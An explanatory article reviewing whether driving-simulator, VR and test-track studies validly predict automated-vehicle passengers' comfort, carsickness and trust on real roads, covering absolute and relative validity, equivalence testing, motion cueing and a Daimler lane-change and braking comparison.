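# Do driving-simulator and virtual-reality studies predict how passengers experience automated vehicles in real traffic?

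## Why automated-vehicle passengers are mostly studied away from traffic

In an automated vehicle (AV), software does the driving and everyone inside is a passenger. Their ride depends on how the software brakes, steers and deals with other road users. Researchers want to know whether passengers are comfortable, get carsick and trust the vehicle, but most of the evidence comes from outside ordinary traffic. Bhide, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Defining, measuring, and modeling passenger's in-vehicle experience and acceptance of automated vehicles*, reviewed ways of measuring how people respond inside a vehicle, and most of the studies they analysed used a driving simulator or virtual reality. Schneider, Pavlitska and Zöllner (2026), in *User Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, add that research on acceptance relies on surveys, simulators and staged rides, often with too many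 participants who already like new technology. Such findings may not hold on real roads, or they may hold for comfort but not for carsickness or trust.

An AV joining a motorway from a slip road might accelerate alongside a lorry and then drop into the gap behind it, while its passenger uses a handset to rate discomfort from 0 to 10. In a simulator that doesn't move, the passenger sees and hears the merge but feels no push from the seat and knows the lorry is only a picture. In a real car, the passenger feels the push and the sideways pull, and the lorry is real. If the passenger answers 3 in the simulator and 5 in the car, the missing motion, the missing danger or both could explain the difference. Equal ratings would not prove much either, because annoyance at crude graphics can raise the simulator rating about as much as worry about a real lorry raises the rating in the car.

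In *Portobello*, Bu, Li and colleagues (2024) made almost this comparison, but with pedestrian crossings instead of the merge. Thirty-two people sat in the passenger seat of a simulator, a stationary Fiat 500 facing three projector screens, and also rode in a car on Roosevelt Island in New York. Half used the simulator first. On five-point scales, they rated the simulator as safer (4.58 against 4.16) and less uncomfortable (1.71 against 2.35, though the statistical evidence for this difference was weak). Their ratings of trust and anxiety were about the same in both.

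In the road session, participants wore a headset that added virtual pedestrians to live video of the street, and many disliked its weight. They also knew that a researcher was driving, although a black panel in the headset image hid the researcher from view. One participant admitted forgetting to pretend that an AI was driving when answering the trust question. The road scores therefore partly measure discomfort with the headset and trust in the researcher's driving.

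### How a passenger differs from a driver

Researchers have compared simulators with real roads for decades, mostly with drivers. According to *DReyeVR* (2022), a paper on a headset simulator, drivers' behaviour usually carries over to the road in relative terms, even where it does not in absolute terms. For example, a change that slows drivers down in the simulator usually slows them down on the road too, though their actual speeds may differ. This finding may not apply to passengers.

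Schneider and colleagues see control as the central difference between drivers and passengers. Drivers can shape their own experience by controlling the vehicle, for example by slowing down if they dislike the speed, while passengers control almost nothing. Bhide and colleagues suggest that passengers may perceive more risk because they lack this control and may not understand what the vehicle is about to do. They cite a study of Tesla users in which drivers reported switching the automation off because their passengers were uncomfortable.

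Control affects sickness as well. *Why is the driver rarely motion sick?* (1991) reports an experiment in which 22 pairs of people were exposed to nauseating rotation. One member of each pair controlled the rotation and the head movements, and the other went through the same motion passively. Those in control reported significantly fewer symptoms. The researchers had matched the two groups for vision, activity and the predictability of the motion, so foresight alone does not explain the result. The experiment used a rotating device, however, and in a car the passenger usually lacks foresight as well as control, because only the driver knows about a turn before the car begins it.

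Studies that validate simulators for drivers can compare speed, lane position or braking. Passengers don't control any of these, so studies of passengers have to compare feelings, bodily responses and perhaps where people look. Bu and colleagues point out that AV studies often give participants something else to do, which takes their eyes off the screens. In a simulator without motion, the screens provide most of the experience of riding. A driver has to keep watching them, so a setup that works well enough for driving research may give a passenger with a phone almost nothing to respond to.

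### The test settings

Researchers use eight main settings. In rough order of closeness to an ordinary trip:

| Setting | Motion | Traffic | Danger | Who or what drives | What researchers control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | None | Filmed or animated | None | Nobody; it is a recording | Everything on the screen |
| Fixed-base simulator | None, or some vibration | Virtual | None | Simulation software | Every event and its timing |
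| Virtual-reality headset in a laboratory | Usually none | Virtual, on all sides | None | Simulation software | Every event and its timing |
| Moving-base simulator | Part of a car's acceleration | Virtual | None | Simulation software | Events, timing and motion |
| Test track | Full | None, or staged | Low | AV software or a trained driver | Route, speed and other vehicles |
| Wizard-of-Oz ride | Full | Real, on a public road | Real | A hidden or disguised human | Route, cover story and, roughly, driving style |
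| AV with a safety operator | Full | Real, on a public road | Real, with a human backup | AV software | Route and choice of participants |
| Driverless taxi | Full | Real | Real | AV software | Very little |

The order is only rough, and the simpler settings can include some real elements. Flohr, Janetzko and colleagues (2020) simulated a shared AV with immersive video. The video could not respond to anyone, but an actor playing a fellow passenger got on and off in person and sat in the next seat.

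Fixed-base simulators vary a lot. The one in *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception* has a fully equipped car mock-up, mirrors and a 180-degree view. The one in *TRUCE-AV* (2025) has car seats, a steering wheel, pedals and three LCD screens. Closeness to reality is usually called fidelity. In *Simulation for All*, Azimi and Tavakoli (2025) apply the term to the picture, the motion, the sound, the physical controls and the mental demands on the user. A simulator can have high fidelity in one of these and low fidelity in another.

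A headset fills the field of view but hides the cabin. Ebel, Miazga and colleagues (2026), in *MRDRIVE*, regard the loss of physical contact with the dashboard and touchscreen as the main weakness of virtual-reality simulators. Their own system uses the headset's cameras to show a real cabin inside a virtual street. They also describe systems in which the participant wears the headset in a real car while a test driver drives. The participant then feels real motion while seeing a virtual street, so a headset study can be much closer to real driving conditions than its row in the table suggests.

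Moving-base simulators put the person on a motion platform, which has too little room to reproduce a car's longer accelerations. A car that accelerates at 2 metres per second squared for five seconds gets 25 metres ahead of one that holds its speed. The Delft platform used in *Does the Testing Environment Matter?* (Papaioannou and Shyrokau, 2026) has 0.67 metres of travel, and the same acceleration would use that up in under a second. Simulators therefore use motion cueing, which turns a car's accelerations into movements the platform can make. It keeps the short, sharp movements and weakens the long ones, or replaces part of them with a slight tilt of the platform.

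A test track gives passengers the full motion of a real car, but without the unexpected events of public traffic. A Wizard-of-Oz ride can have real motion and real traffic, with a hidden human driver standing in for the automation. The deception is hard to keep up. When Bu and colleagues tried it in pilot sessions, the sound of the pedals and steering wheel quickly gave the driver away on complex roads, so they told their participants that a person was driving.

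In the next setting, the automation is real, but a safety operator who can take over is also on board. German law requires one, and Schneider and colleagues had one in both their automated shuttle and their automated car. In the car, the operator sat behind the wheel, next to the participant, which probably affected how safe people felt. Only driverless taxis, which now carry paying passengers in a number of cities, offer real automation without an operator, but researchers lose control over the ride.

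### What researchers measure

Five outcomes come up again and again:

- Comfort is a feeling of physical and mental ease during the ride.
- Carsickness is motion sickness in a car, from slight dizziness through nausea to vomiting.
- Trust is the passenger's willingness to rely on the vehicle to drive properly.
- Perceived safety is how safe the passenger feels, whatever the actual risk.
- Arousal is how activated a person is, from calm to excited. Fear and delight can both raise it.

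A passenger may trust the vehicle completely and still feel ill. Comfort and discomfort may also need separate measures. In *Guidelines for using high-level driving simulators in user studies*, Wang, Osvalder and Höstmad (2025) object that researchers often treat the two as one thing, when discomfort comes from physical strain and comfort from well-being. On that view, a ride without discomfort is not necessarily comfortable.

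Rating scales are the most common instrument. Bhide and colleagues describe a widely used trust questionnaire with 12 statements, five of them about distrust. They also describe a slider from 0 to 100 for rating perceived risk at different points of a route. Many researchers measure motion sickness with the Misery Scale, on which higher numbers mean worse symptoms. In Papaioannou and Shyrokau's study, participants gave a rating every minute, and the session stopped at 6, which means slight nausea.

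A questionnaire after the ride gives one answer for the whole ride, and people forget how they felt along the way. Handsets and buttons let passengers rate each moment as it happens. The Self-Assessment Manikin collects similar ratings with pictures. Passengers pick one small figure from each of three rows of five to show how pleasant the feeling is, how strong their arousal is and how much in control they feel. Schneider and colleagues found that choosing among five figures took too long in a moving vehicle, so they cut each row to three emojis in a phone and tablet app.

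Researchers can record bodily signals without asking the passenger anything. Skin conductance, the skin's electrical conductivity, rises with sweating and serves as a sign of arousal. Chest sensors or watches measure heart rate, and researchers often add heart-rate variability, the variation in time between beats, which tends to fall under stress. A belt around the chest can record breathing. Researchers cannot tell from any of these signals alone what caused a change. For example, muscle movement affects skin conductance, and heat and humidity may also affect it.

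Many studies combine several instruments. In *TRUCE-AV*, participants filled in a trust questionnaire before and after the simulator session, used a handheld device to report discomfort during the drive, rated their sickness from 0 to 10 and wore a heart-rate sensor.

### The case for simulators

Safety is an obvious and strong argument for studying passengers away from traffic. De Winter, van Leeuwen and Happee (2012), in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Driving Simulators*, note that a simulator lets researchers put people into dangerous situations that would be ethically difficult in a real vehicle. In the study by Bu and colleagues, for example, the vehicle stopped at crossings and asked the passenger whether it was safe to go on. At the first crossing with a pedestrian about to step out, 11 participants told it to proceed, and six virtual collisions followed. Four of the six happened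 in the session on the real street, where only the pedestrians were virtual.

Repeatability matters just as much when comparing two ways of driving. If one passenger merges behind a lorry and the next merges onto an empty road, a difference in their ratings is weak evidence about the software. Papaioannou and Shyrokau point out that even a fully automated vehicle cannot reproduce the same drive on a public road, because pedestrians, other vehicles and traffic lights intervene. The road sessions on Roosevelt Island, for example, included rain, overtaking vehicles and geese. In a simulator, every passenger can get the same lorry at the same distance. *Long-Term One-Year Stability of Discomfort Perception* depended on this kind of control because it examined whether people's discomfort in automated driving stays stable over a year.

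Wang and colleagues interviewed six simulator technicians and eight researchers, and 13 of the 14 named safety and repeatability as advantages. Eight mentioned efficiency. A simulator can switch between vehicle models quickly, whereas participants in real-car studies finish with one car before starting on the next, and their standards may drift in between. All 14 thought that simulators save time in the long run, although several complained that new scenarios take a long time to build. Enthusiasm is to be expected from people who had made careers of using simulators, but the advantages they listed are hard to dispute.

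Cost is a weaker argument for simulators than it seems, since the cheap ones save money largely by leaving out motion. According to the figures in *DReyeVR*, a headset system costs a few thousand dollars, while a room of projection screens costs hundreds of thousands. The most realistic simulators, which have a full cab and a motion platform, are too expensive for most academic laboratories.

Simulators also let people try vehicles that have not been built or are not yet legal to drive in the relevant place. Peng and colleagues (2023) observed that, for safety reasons, most AV prototypes on real roads ran slowly on constrained routes. Researchers who wanted passengers to judge a motorway merge therefore had few alternatives to a simulator.

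The absence of danger is also a drawback, as de Winter and colleagues note. They repeat a thought experiment by the traffic-safety researcher Leonard Evans, who imagined a real car with a reset button that undoes every crash, including any injuries. Because the car's motion, view and sounds would be perfectly realistic, a better simulator could not teach researchers anything that this car couldn't. Researchers probably could not use either one to study a passenger's fear of a real collision.

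Merging onto a motorway is also hard to simulate for a more practical reason. It takes a long acceleration and then a move sideways, and the technicians Wang and colleagues interviewed advised against using simulators for prolonged acceleration, braking and large sideways manoeuvres, because the platform runs out of space.

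## What it means for a simulator study to be valid

Calling a simulator valid means little without saying what it is valid for. *Driving Simulator Validation Studies* (Blana, 1996) quotes two researchers who wrote that "an absolute and global validity has no meaning". For example, a simulator that cannot reproduce the full motion of a motorway merge may still show which of two merges passengers prefer, but it may be useless for finding out whether either is comfortable enough to offer to the public.

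### Physical and behavioural validity

Physical validity is how closely a simulator reproduces the sights, sounds and motion of the real vehicle. Engineers can check much of it with instruments, for example by comparing accelerations at the seat. Behavioural validity is how closely people's responses in the simulator match their responses in the real vehicle. The term comes from research on drivers, but a passenger's comfort ratings, nausea and heart rate also count as responses. To check behavioural validity, researchers need to measure people's responses in both settings.

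Blana overstates the case in calling physical validity an absolutely necessary condition for behavioural validity. Klüver, Herrigel and colleagues (2016), in *The behavioral validity of dual-task driving performance in fixed and moving base*, cite experiments on sideways motion in which driving performance or perceived realism was best at 60 to 70% of the real acceleration. They also compared five simulators at the carmaker Daimler with a real motorway. In a simulator with only a seat, a dashboard and three flat screens, drivers' lane keeping and following distance were slightly closer to those on the road than in one with a complete Mercedes body and about the same field of view. The two also used different models of the car's dynamics, so the bodywork may not explain the result, but the complete car clearly gave no large advantage.

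Some physical details of a simulator matter for some judgements. Blana describes an experiment by Staplin in which people judged the last safe moment to turn in front of an oncoming car. They wanted a larger gap when the car approached faster, both on a real road and when watching high-resolution cinema film, but projected video and a television monitor gave different results. Loss of detail is the likely cause, because the projected video showed the car at the right size and in the right perspective but had fewer than 400 lines of resolution, compared with more than 3,000 for the film. Passengers might also need that detail to judge whether an AV has pulled out too close to a lorry, though they probably wouldn't need it if they were reading a phone during hard braking.

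### Why looking right is not enough

Face validity means that a simulator looks realistic to the people who use it or decide whether to buy it. It has some value, since participants may not take a crude simulator seriously. But Blana warns against substituting it for tested validity and reports that a more realistic look did not necessarily improve the behavioural validity of a simulator at the Swedish institute VTI. Content validity is a more formal version of the same check, in which experts judge whether the simulation contains what matters in the real setting.

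*Face and Content Validity of an Automated Vehicle Road Course* (Classen, Wersal and colleagues, 2020) applied both checks to a simulated version of an automated shuttle route in Gainesville, Florida. The researchers showed slides and video clips of the real and simulated routes to seven members of their own institute, who made six comments about similarities and 15 about mismatches. The researchers then added foliage, more varied pedestrians and a jaywalker. Nobody discussed the mountains behind the simulated city, which were there to reduce simulator sickness, and the researchers suspect that their colleagues knew simulators too well to find the mountains odd.

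Next, seven outside experts compared 17 features of the two routes. Each feature's score was the share of experts who called the routes "mostly alike". The average score was 0.83, just above the accepted threshold of 0.80, but only 11 of the 17 features reached the researchers' target of 0.86. They describe the overall score as the share of features that met this target, but that share is 0.65, which is below the threshold. Traffic flow scored 0.57, partly because the simulated vehicle braked abruptly. The experts judged the real route from a video shot in an ordinary car because federal restrictions prevented filming inside the shuttle.

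Even perfect scores would not have established behavioural validity, because the experts rated how closely the two routes resembled each other, not how they felt on a ride. Simulator participants sit facing forwards in the driver's seat of a car and feel little vibration, whereas shuttle passengers face the middle of the cabin and feel the road. Classen and colleagues assumed that people would perceive the routes more similarly if the routes matched more closely, but a validation study should test that assumption. They accept that their results do not yet support generalisations, and they planned to ask people who had experienced both settings next.

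Ecological validity means that the setting resembles the part of life under study. An ordinary taxi trip has more of it than a ride in a laboratory, regardless of how passengers rate either one. Researchers often use the term loosely. For example, Bu and colleagues cite as evidence of ecological validity a study that repeated a road experiment in a fixed-base simulator and found similar eye movements. That result is evidence of behavioural validity, because it shows that people behaved similarly in the two settings, not that the settings were alike.

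External validity is the extent to which a result holds for other people, places, vehicles and situations. A simulator might match the road closely for one group of people and badly for another. In Klüver and colleagues' fixed-base simulators, older participants (about 55 rather than 46), especially women, had more trouble keeping their lane and their distance while using the car's infotainment system. This pattern was weak or absent in the moving-base simulators and on the road. Researchers using only the fixed-base simulators would therefore have reported an age effect caused largely by the equipment.

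### Absolute and relative validity

Researchers most often distinguish between absolute and relative validity, following Blaauw's *Driving Experience and Task Demands in Simulator and Instrumented Car* (1982). A measure has absolute validity if it takes the same values in the simulator and in a real car, and relative validity if the differences between conditions agree across the two settings. Blaauw compared experienced and inexperienced drivers on a straight road, both in a fixed-base simulator at the Dutch institute TNO and in a real car fitted with measuring equipment. According to Blana's account of the results, drivers' control of speed and distance had good validity of both kinds, but their steering had only relative validity because they wandered more within the lane in the simulator.

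For relative validity, Blaauw required only that the differences between conditions have the same order and direction in the simulator as on the road. Later researchers added that the differences must be the same size, and Klüver and colleagues require them to be numerically identical. Blana defines absolute validity as roughly equal "performance differences", which is close to what Klüver and colleagues call relative validity. Two papers that both report relative validity may therefore have found quite different things.

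For example, suppose passengers rate the comfort of gentle and hard braking from 1 to 7, where 7 is the most comfortable, and a company will only use a braking style that scores at least 4.5.

| Setting (invented ratings) | Gentle braking | Hard braking | Gentle minus hard | Average | Styles that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 6.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 5.0 | Gentle |
| Simulator A | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 | Gentle |
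| Simulator B | 5.0 | 4.6 | 0.4 | 4.8 | Both |
| Simulator C | 4.5 | 5.5 | −1.0 | 5.0 | Both |

Simulator A has relative but not absolute validity, because its ratings are all one point lower than on the road but the gap between the braking styles is the same. Simulator B ranks the braking styles in the right order but shrinks the gap to a fifth of its real size, so it meets Blaauw's definition of relative validity but not the stricter one. Simulator C has neither kind of validity, because its passengers prefer hard braking, while passengers on the road prefer gentle braking.

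If the company only wants to know which style is more comfortable, simulators A and B both give the right answer and C gives the wrong one. But suppose gentle braking makes trips slower, and the company will accept the delay only if comfort improves by at least one point. Simulator A still leads to the right choice, but B shows a gain of only 0.4, so the company would keep the hard braking and miss a real gain of 2.0.

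It is harder to predict whether a ride will meet the pass mark. On the road, only gentle braking passes. Simulator A gives the same result, but only by luck. Its ratings are all one point too low, so it would wrongly fail any ride that scores from 4.5 up to just under 5.5 on the road. Hard braking passes in simulators B and C, although real passengers would rate it at 4.0. The company could correct A's ratings by adding a point, but it would need road ratings to discover the error, and it would have to assume that the error is the same for other manoeuvres.

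### Testing whether two settings agree

Ratings vary from person to person, so researchers need a statistical test to judge whether a difference between the simulator and the road could be due to chance. They usually look for two effects. A main effect of setting means that ratings are higher or lower on average in the simulator than on the road, which counts against absolute validity. An interaction between setting and condition means that a change of condition, such as harder braking, affects ratings differently in the simulator than on the road, which counts against both relative and absolute validity.

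In the invented example, A has a main effect of one point and no interaction. B has a main effect of only 0.2 points, but its gap between braking styles is 1.6 points too small. C has no main effect because its average of 5.0 equals the road average. Researchers who compared only the averages would pick C as the best simulator.

Klüver and colleagues applied this approach to 310 people, with 50 to 53 in each of six settings: the road and five simulator set-ups, two of them moving-base. Drivers followed a car at 90 kilometres per hour while doing five kinds of task, such as tuning the radio or entering an address. In the fixed-base simulators, the difference from the road explained 46 to 64% of the variation in lane keeping that their statistical model predicted, compared with 10 to 13% in the moving-base simulators. The interaction between setting and task explained no more than about 3%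 for any measure, so they concluded that all five simulators had relative validity.

That conclusion depended on judging effects by their size. The interaction was statistically significant for task completion time, so under a strict rule Klüver and colleagues would have rejected relative validity. They accepted it because the interaction explained less than 1% of the variation, and that decision seems reasonable.

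They used similar reasoning to accept absolute validity for task time in three of the simulators, though they admitted this was arguable. The reasoning is weaker here because their regression results imply that tasks took roughly 11 to 14% longer in those simulators than on the road. This difference looks small as a share of the variation mainly because the tasks varied so much in length, with the longest taking nearly three times as long as the shortest. A designer who needs to know whether a task takes 20 seconds or 23 would not treat those values as the same.

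The choice of scale also affects whether a simulator passes a test of relative validity. Klüver and colleagues analysed the logarithms of their measurements, so equal differences in their analysis correspond to equal percentage differences in the original measurements. A simulator that doubled every value would pass such a test, even though it would also double the gaps between conditions.

#### Why "no significant difference" does not show agreement

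Suppose passengers rate a ride 0.2 points more comfortable on the road than in a simulator, and this estimate has a standard error of 0.3. The standard error is roughly how far the estimate would typically be from the true difference if researchers repeated the study with new people. An ordinary significance test checks whether the data are compatible with no difference. They are, because 0.2 is less than one standard error from zero, and the test requires about two to rule out no difference. But a true difference of 0.6 is also compatible with the data, because it is only 1.3 standard errors from the estimate. The study therefore doesn't establish whether comfort ratings in the simulator match those on the road.

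The textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* calls it a common logical error to conclude "no effect" from a non-significant result. In validation research, this error also makes a simulator more likely to pass as valid in a small study, because fewer participants mean a larger standard error and a better chance of finding no significant difference. The 12 more recent validation studies that Blana compared had 20 participants on average, and one had seven. Very large studies can lead researchers to reject a simulator over a difference too small to matter.

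Equivalence testing assumes that a meaningful difference exists unless the data rule it out. Before collecting data, researchers choose a margin, the largest difference they are willing to ignore. They then run two tests, one to rule out a difference above the margin and one to rule out a difference as large in the other direction. If each test allows a 5% chance of error, this is equivalent to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the negative and positive margins.

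With a difference of 0.2 and a standard error of 0.3, the interval is 0.2 plus or minus 1.645 times 0.3, or about −0.29 to 0.69. If the margin is 0.5, the simulator fails, because the true difference could plausibly be larger. With about four times as many participants, the standard error would fall to about 0.15. If the estimate stayed at 0.2, the interval would then run from about −0.05 to 0.45, and the simulator would pass. An even larger study might find a statistically significant difference still well inside the margin, which would mean that the settings differ, but not by enough to matter.

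Researchers can test relative validity the same way, by applying the margin to the difference between the gaps, which is 1.6 for Simulator B. This difference combines four averages instead of two, so estimating it well often takes more participants, although having the same people rate both braking styles helps.

The margin is the weak point of equivalence testing, since any simulator will pass if the margin is wide enough. It should depend on the decision the study will inform. If a company would change its software to gain half a point of comfort, the margin should be smaller than half a point. Blana complained in 1996 that researchers claimed absolute validity without giving their thresholds, which equivalence testing at least requires them to state.

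Bayes factors are an alternative. They compare how well the data fit "no difference" with how well they fit a range of plausible differences, so they can provide evidence that there is no difference. The result depends on which differences the researchers considered plausible.

In *Establishing driving simulator validity*, Himmels, Weigl and colleagues (2024) found through a systematic literature search that most of the studies had inferred validity from non-significant results. They recommend equivalence tests or Bayes factors instead. *Practical Considerations Towards a Common Understanding of Driving Simulator Validity* (2024) gives similar advice. It also recommends that researchers who keep using ordinary significance tests report effect sizes and consider statistical power, the chance that a study will detect a real difference.

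### Is relative validity enough?

Many researchers think relative validity is enough for most purposes. Klüver and colleagues call it "usually sufficient", because most driving studies compare conditions. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021), a review of research on where drivers look, also treats it as acceptable in most cases. The argument works for choosing the more comfortable of two braking styles, but less well for passengers in general.

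The strict definition is needed partly because Simulator B would have relative validity in Blaauw's sense but would still mislead anyone weighing comfort against journey time.

Many questions about passengers also aren't comparisons. An operator may want to know how many people will feel sick on a 20-minute trip, or whether passengers who ride without a safety operator will feel safe enough to book again. A simulator can answer these questions only if it has absolute validity or its results are corrected using road data. Klüver and colleagues make a similar exception for drivers, for example when engineers need to know how much warning a driver needs before taking over from the automation.

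An error in the overall level of ratings can also distort comparisons. If a simulator makes almost everyone feel safe, it leaves little room to show that one AV feels safer than another. In Bu and colleagues' study, a more cautious driving style could have raised the safety rating by at most 0.42 points in the simulator before it reached the top of the scale, compared with 0.84 on the road.

A simulator can have relative validity for one comparison but not for another. It may rank braking styles correctly but rank merges wrongly if its platform reproduces sideways motion badly. If the simulator also gets the size of the differences about right, relative validity is enough for choosing between rides similar to those researchers have already compared on the road, but not for deciding whether a ride is acceptable.

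### What reviews of validation studies have found

Blana found that, in then-recent studies, both cheap and expensive simulators had relative validity but poor absolute validity. Later evidence is less encouraging. Wynne, Beanland and Salmon's *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies* (2019) covered 44 studies that directly compared a simulator with driving on a road. The simulator achieved absolute or relative validity in about half of them, and a third produced non-valid results. More realistic simulators were not reliably more valid.

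If many of the successful studies relied on non-significant results, as Himmels and colleagues found to be common, some may have been too small to detect a problem. Some of the failures may reflect differences too small to matter.

Results also vary by measure. According to *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention*, Wynne and colleagues found only non-valid results for gaze measures, however sophisticated the simulator. The same review says, however, that Robbins and colleagues compared a simulator with the road and found absolute validity in situations of medium to high demand. How well a simulator reproduces speed or lane position is therefore a poor guide to whether people look around as they would on the road, let alone whether they feel the same.

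The road drives in these comparisons are often artificial too. Only one of the 12 more recent studies in Blana's comparison used data from ordinary road users. Most used specially equipped cars on a road or test track, where drivers knew someone was watching. In Klüver and colleagues' road sessions, a driving instructor sat next to the driver and an experimenter sat in the back. Agreement with such a session shows that the simulator matches a supervised drive, which may differ from an ordinary one.

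Validation studies are also rare. Bu and colleagues point out that the 44 studies made up less than 0.25% of the simulator research that Wynne and colleagues surveyed. Wynne and colleagues want researchers to validate their own simulators rather than rely on results from similar ones, because each set-up is unique. Taken to its limit, this would require a road study for every simulator study and remove much of the saving in time and cost. It would be more practical to validate a simulator on a few manoeuvres that span the range of interest and use it only within that range.

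Most of this evidence concerns drivers, and Wynne and colleagues list measures such as speed, lane position and driving errors. A few researchers have tried validating simulators with ratings instead, including passengers' ratings of comfort on a test track. Wei (2025) had professional drivers rate two steering-assistance systems in a high-fidelity moving simulator and in a real car. Their ratings of perceived safety and most other aspects supported absolute validity. Ratings of two aspects, including how strongly one system intervened, differed significantly between the settings, and for those Wei found only relative validity. However, the participants were driving rather than riding as passengers, and professional drivers may give steadier ratings than the public.

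Tomasevic, Horberry and colleagues (2019) came closer to the passenger's situation in *Validation of a Driving Simulator for Research Into Human Factors Issues*. They asked 20 people, on the road and in a simulator, how safe various situations felt in an automated vehicle and how willing they would be to take back control. Passengers in a driverless taxi cannot take back control, so only the safety ratings apply directly to them.

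## Ride comfort: when a moving simulator matches a real car

Comfort is easier to compare across settings than most of what passengers feel, because an automated car can repeat the same lane change on a closed track and a moving-base simulator can reproduce it. Researchers at Daimler did this in an experiment published in 2017. Comfort ratings in the simulator matched those in the real car when the platform reproduced about half of the car's motion, but not when it reproduced all of the sideways motion. This difference probably comes from how simulators convert a car's motion into their own.

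### How a platform imitates a car

A motion-cueing algorithm starts with the accelerations of a real car, either recorded or calculated from a mathematical model. The classical version, still widely used, relies on scaling, washout and tilt. An AV joining a motorway, for instance, might accelerate at 2 metres per second squared for five seconds, the same acceleration as in the earlier example.

Scaling means multiplying the acceleration by a fixed factor. A factor of 0.5 reduces the acceleration to 1 metre per second squared and the distance the platform must travel from 25 metres to 12.5. Few platforms can travel even that far, and the platform would also need space to stop.

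Filters then split the scaled acceleration into fast and slow parts. The fast part is the shove as the car starts to accelerate, and the platform reproduces it by moving forward. The slow part is the steady push that follows. A filter removes it from the platform's forward movement and lets the platform drift back towards its starting point, ready for the next manoeuvre, a process engineers call washout. The drift has to be gentle because it moves the passenger backward while the simulated car is accelerating forward. Van Leeuwen, Cleij and colleagues (2019), in *Time-varying perceived motion mismatch due to motion scaling in curve driving simulation*, describe how, with this kind of filter, a passenger may feel the entry to a bend correctly, lose the sideways push in the middle and feel a false push at the exit.

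Tilting the cabin replaces the missing steady push. If the cabin tips back by about 6 degrees, gravity presses the passenger into the seat as hard as an acceleration of 1 metre per second squared would. The two feel the same as long as the cabin rotates slowly and the picture does not reveal the tilt. In *Effects of motion cueing on longitudinal acceleration perception in a driving simulator*, Lilljebjörn, Kharrazi and colleagues (2026) limited the rotation to 3 degrees per second, which most people are thought not to notice. At that speed, reaching 6 degrees takes about two seconds. Reproducing the acceleration at full strength would require a tilt of nearly 12 degrees, which takes about four seconds, and the merge would be almost over by then.

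The same delay occurs when the acceleration ends. The cabin can't level out at once, so the passenger keeps feeling acceleration after the car has stopped accelerating. Kolff, Jacumet and colleagues (2024), in *Motion Cueing in BMW's Driving Simulation Center*, report that some drivers prefer a stronger push even if they feel the cabin rotate. Ordinary customers liked tilt more than expert drivers did.

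No setting of the algorithm avoids every error, and people disagree about which errors are worst. Lilljebjörn and colleagues had nine expert truck testers accelerate a simulated lorry from a standstill at 1.4 metres per second squared under three settings. The first reproduced the full acceleration and used up a 7.5-metre track in three seconds. The second scaled the acceleration to 70%. The third also scaled it to 70% but relied more on tilt, so it could have sustained the push indefinitely. On average, the testers preferred the first setting to the second and the second to the third, yet they rated the first and third about equally. Nine people were evidently too few to produce a consistent ranking.

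On average, the testers could tell two launches apart when their accelerations differed by 5.4%, and this threshold did not differ significantly between the settings. The study was too small to rule out a difference, but the result suggests that people can still notice which of two rides is rougher when the motion is moderately scaled.

Scaling down a simulator's motion heavily might hide differences between braking styles that people would feel in a car. According to a formula that Lilljebjörn and colleagues cite from earlier simulator research, the smallest change in acceleration people notice is 0.02 metres per second squared plus 2.75% of the acceleration. At 2 metres per second squared, that is a change of about 4%. If a simulator reproduces only 17% of that acceleration, people need a change of about 9% to notice it.

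Newer algorithms make better use of the available room. Model predictive control repeatedly calculates which platform movements will best reproduce the next stretch of driving. Scheidel, Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *A nonlinear real time capable motion cueing algorithm*, trained a neural network by trial and error to do a similar job with less computation. These methods can make the motion more realistic, but Kolff and colleagues warn that they may distort the difference between slow and fast cornering. A car pushes its passengers sideways four times as hard at 80 kilometres per hour as it does in the same bend at 40. The classical algorithm keeps that ratio. A predictive algorithm uses whatever room it has at each moment, so it may push passengers equally hard at both speeds. Each drive through the bend might feel realistic, but the simulator could not then be used to study whether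 passengers mind fast cornering.

### The Daimler experiment

The Daimler team recruited 72 people with an average age of 41, some of them employees. Twenty-eight rode in a Mercedes CLS that drove itself on a test track, and 22 rode in each of two simulator set-ups. Everyone experienced six versions of a lane change and six versions of a deceleration.

In the lane changes, the car reached 50 kilometres per hour and moved left to avoid a stationary vehicle. The versions differed in peak sideways acceleration, which ranged from 0.43 to 2.68 metres per second squared, in how early the peak came, and in how closely the leftward and rightward accelerations matched. In the decelerations, the car slowed down behind a vehicle travelling at 10 kilometres per hour. These versions differed in how abruptly the car began braking, how late it reacted and how quickly it adapted to the slower vehicle. The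 researchers based all 12 versions on driving that people in an earlier study had called comfortable, so none was meant to be alarming.

After each manoeuvre, participants rated how well it matched the way they would want a comfortable automated car to drive, on a scale from 1 to 7 ("exactly this way"). The researchers told them to judge only the manoeuvre and ignore the acceleration leading up to it.

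The simulator had a complete car inside a dome with a 360-degree picture. The dome stood on six movable legs, which slid along a 12.5-metre rail. The researchers could place the car across the rail, which left plenty of room for sideways movement, or along it, which left more room for acceleration and braking. The crosswise set-up reproduced 100% of the sideways acceleration but only about 17% of the forward and braking acceleration. The lengthwise set-up reproduced 50% and 60%, respectively. Both set-ups used accelerations recorded on the track, so errors in a mathematical model of the car cannot explain the results.

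The table compares each set-up with the track. Effect sizes range from 0 to 1 and give the share of the variation that an effect explains, after removing the variation explained by the other effects.

| Set-up and manoeuvre | Overall difference from track | Effect size | Interaction with version | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengthwise, lane change | F = 1.93, p = 0.17 | 0.04 | F = 1.73, p = 0.16 | 0.03 |
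| Lengthwise, deceleration | F = 0.66, p = 0.42 | 0.01 | F = 1.39, p = 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Crosswise, lane change | F = 8.52, p = 0.005 | 0.15 | F = 9.70, p < 0.0001 | 0.17 |
| Crosswise, deceleration | F = 4.07, p = 0.05 | 0.08 | F = 2.36, p = 0.05 | 0.05 |

The researchers concluded that the lengthwise set-up had absolute and relative validity for both manoeuvres. They rejected relative validity for lane changes in the crosswise set-up, even though it reproduced the sideways motion more accurately. As peak sideways acceleration rose, comfort fell mildly on the track but steeply in the crosswise simulator. Designers using that simulator would therefore have greatly overestimated how sensitive passengers in the car were to brisk lane changes.

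During the crosswise decelerations, passengers in the simulator felt about a sixth of the braking, yet the pattern of their ratings differed only slightly from that on the track. The best predictor of comfort in these manoeuvres was how quickly the car adapted to the slower vehicle ahead, which passengers could see as well as feel. They may have judged the braking largely by eye, though this would be harder for someone reading a phone.

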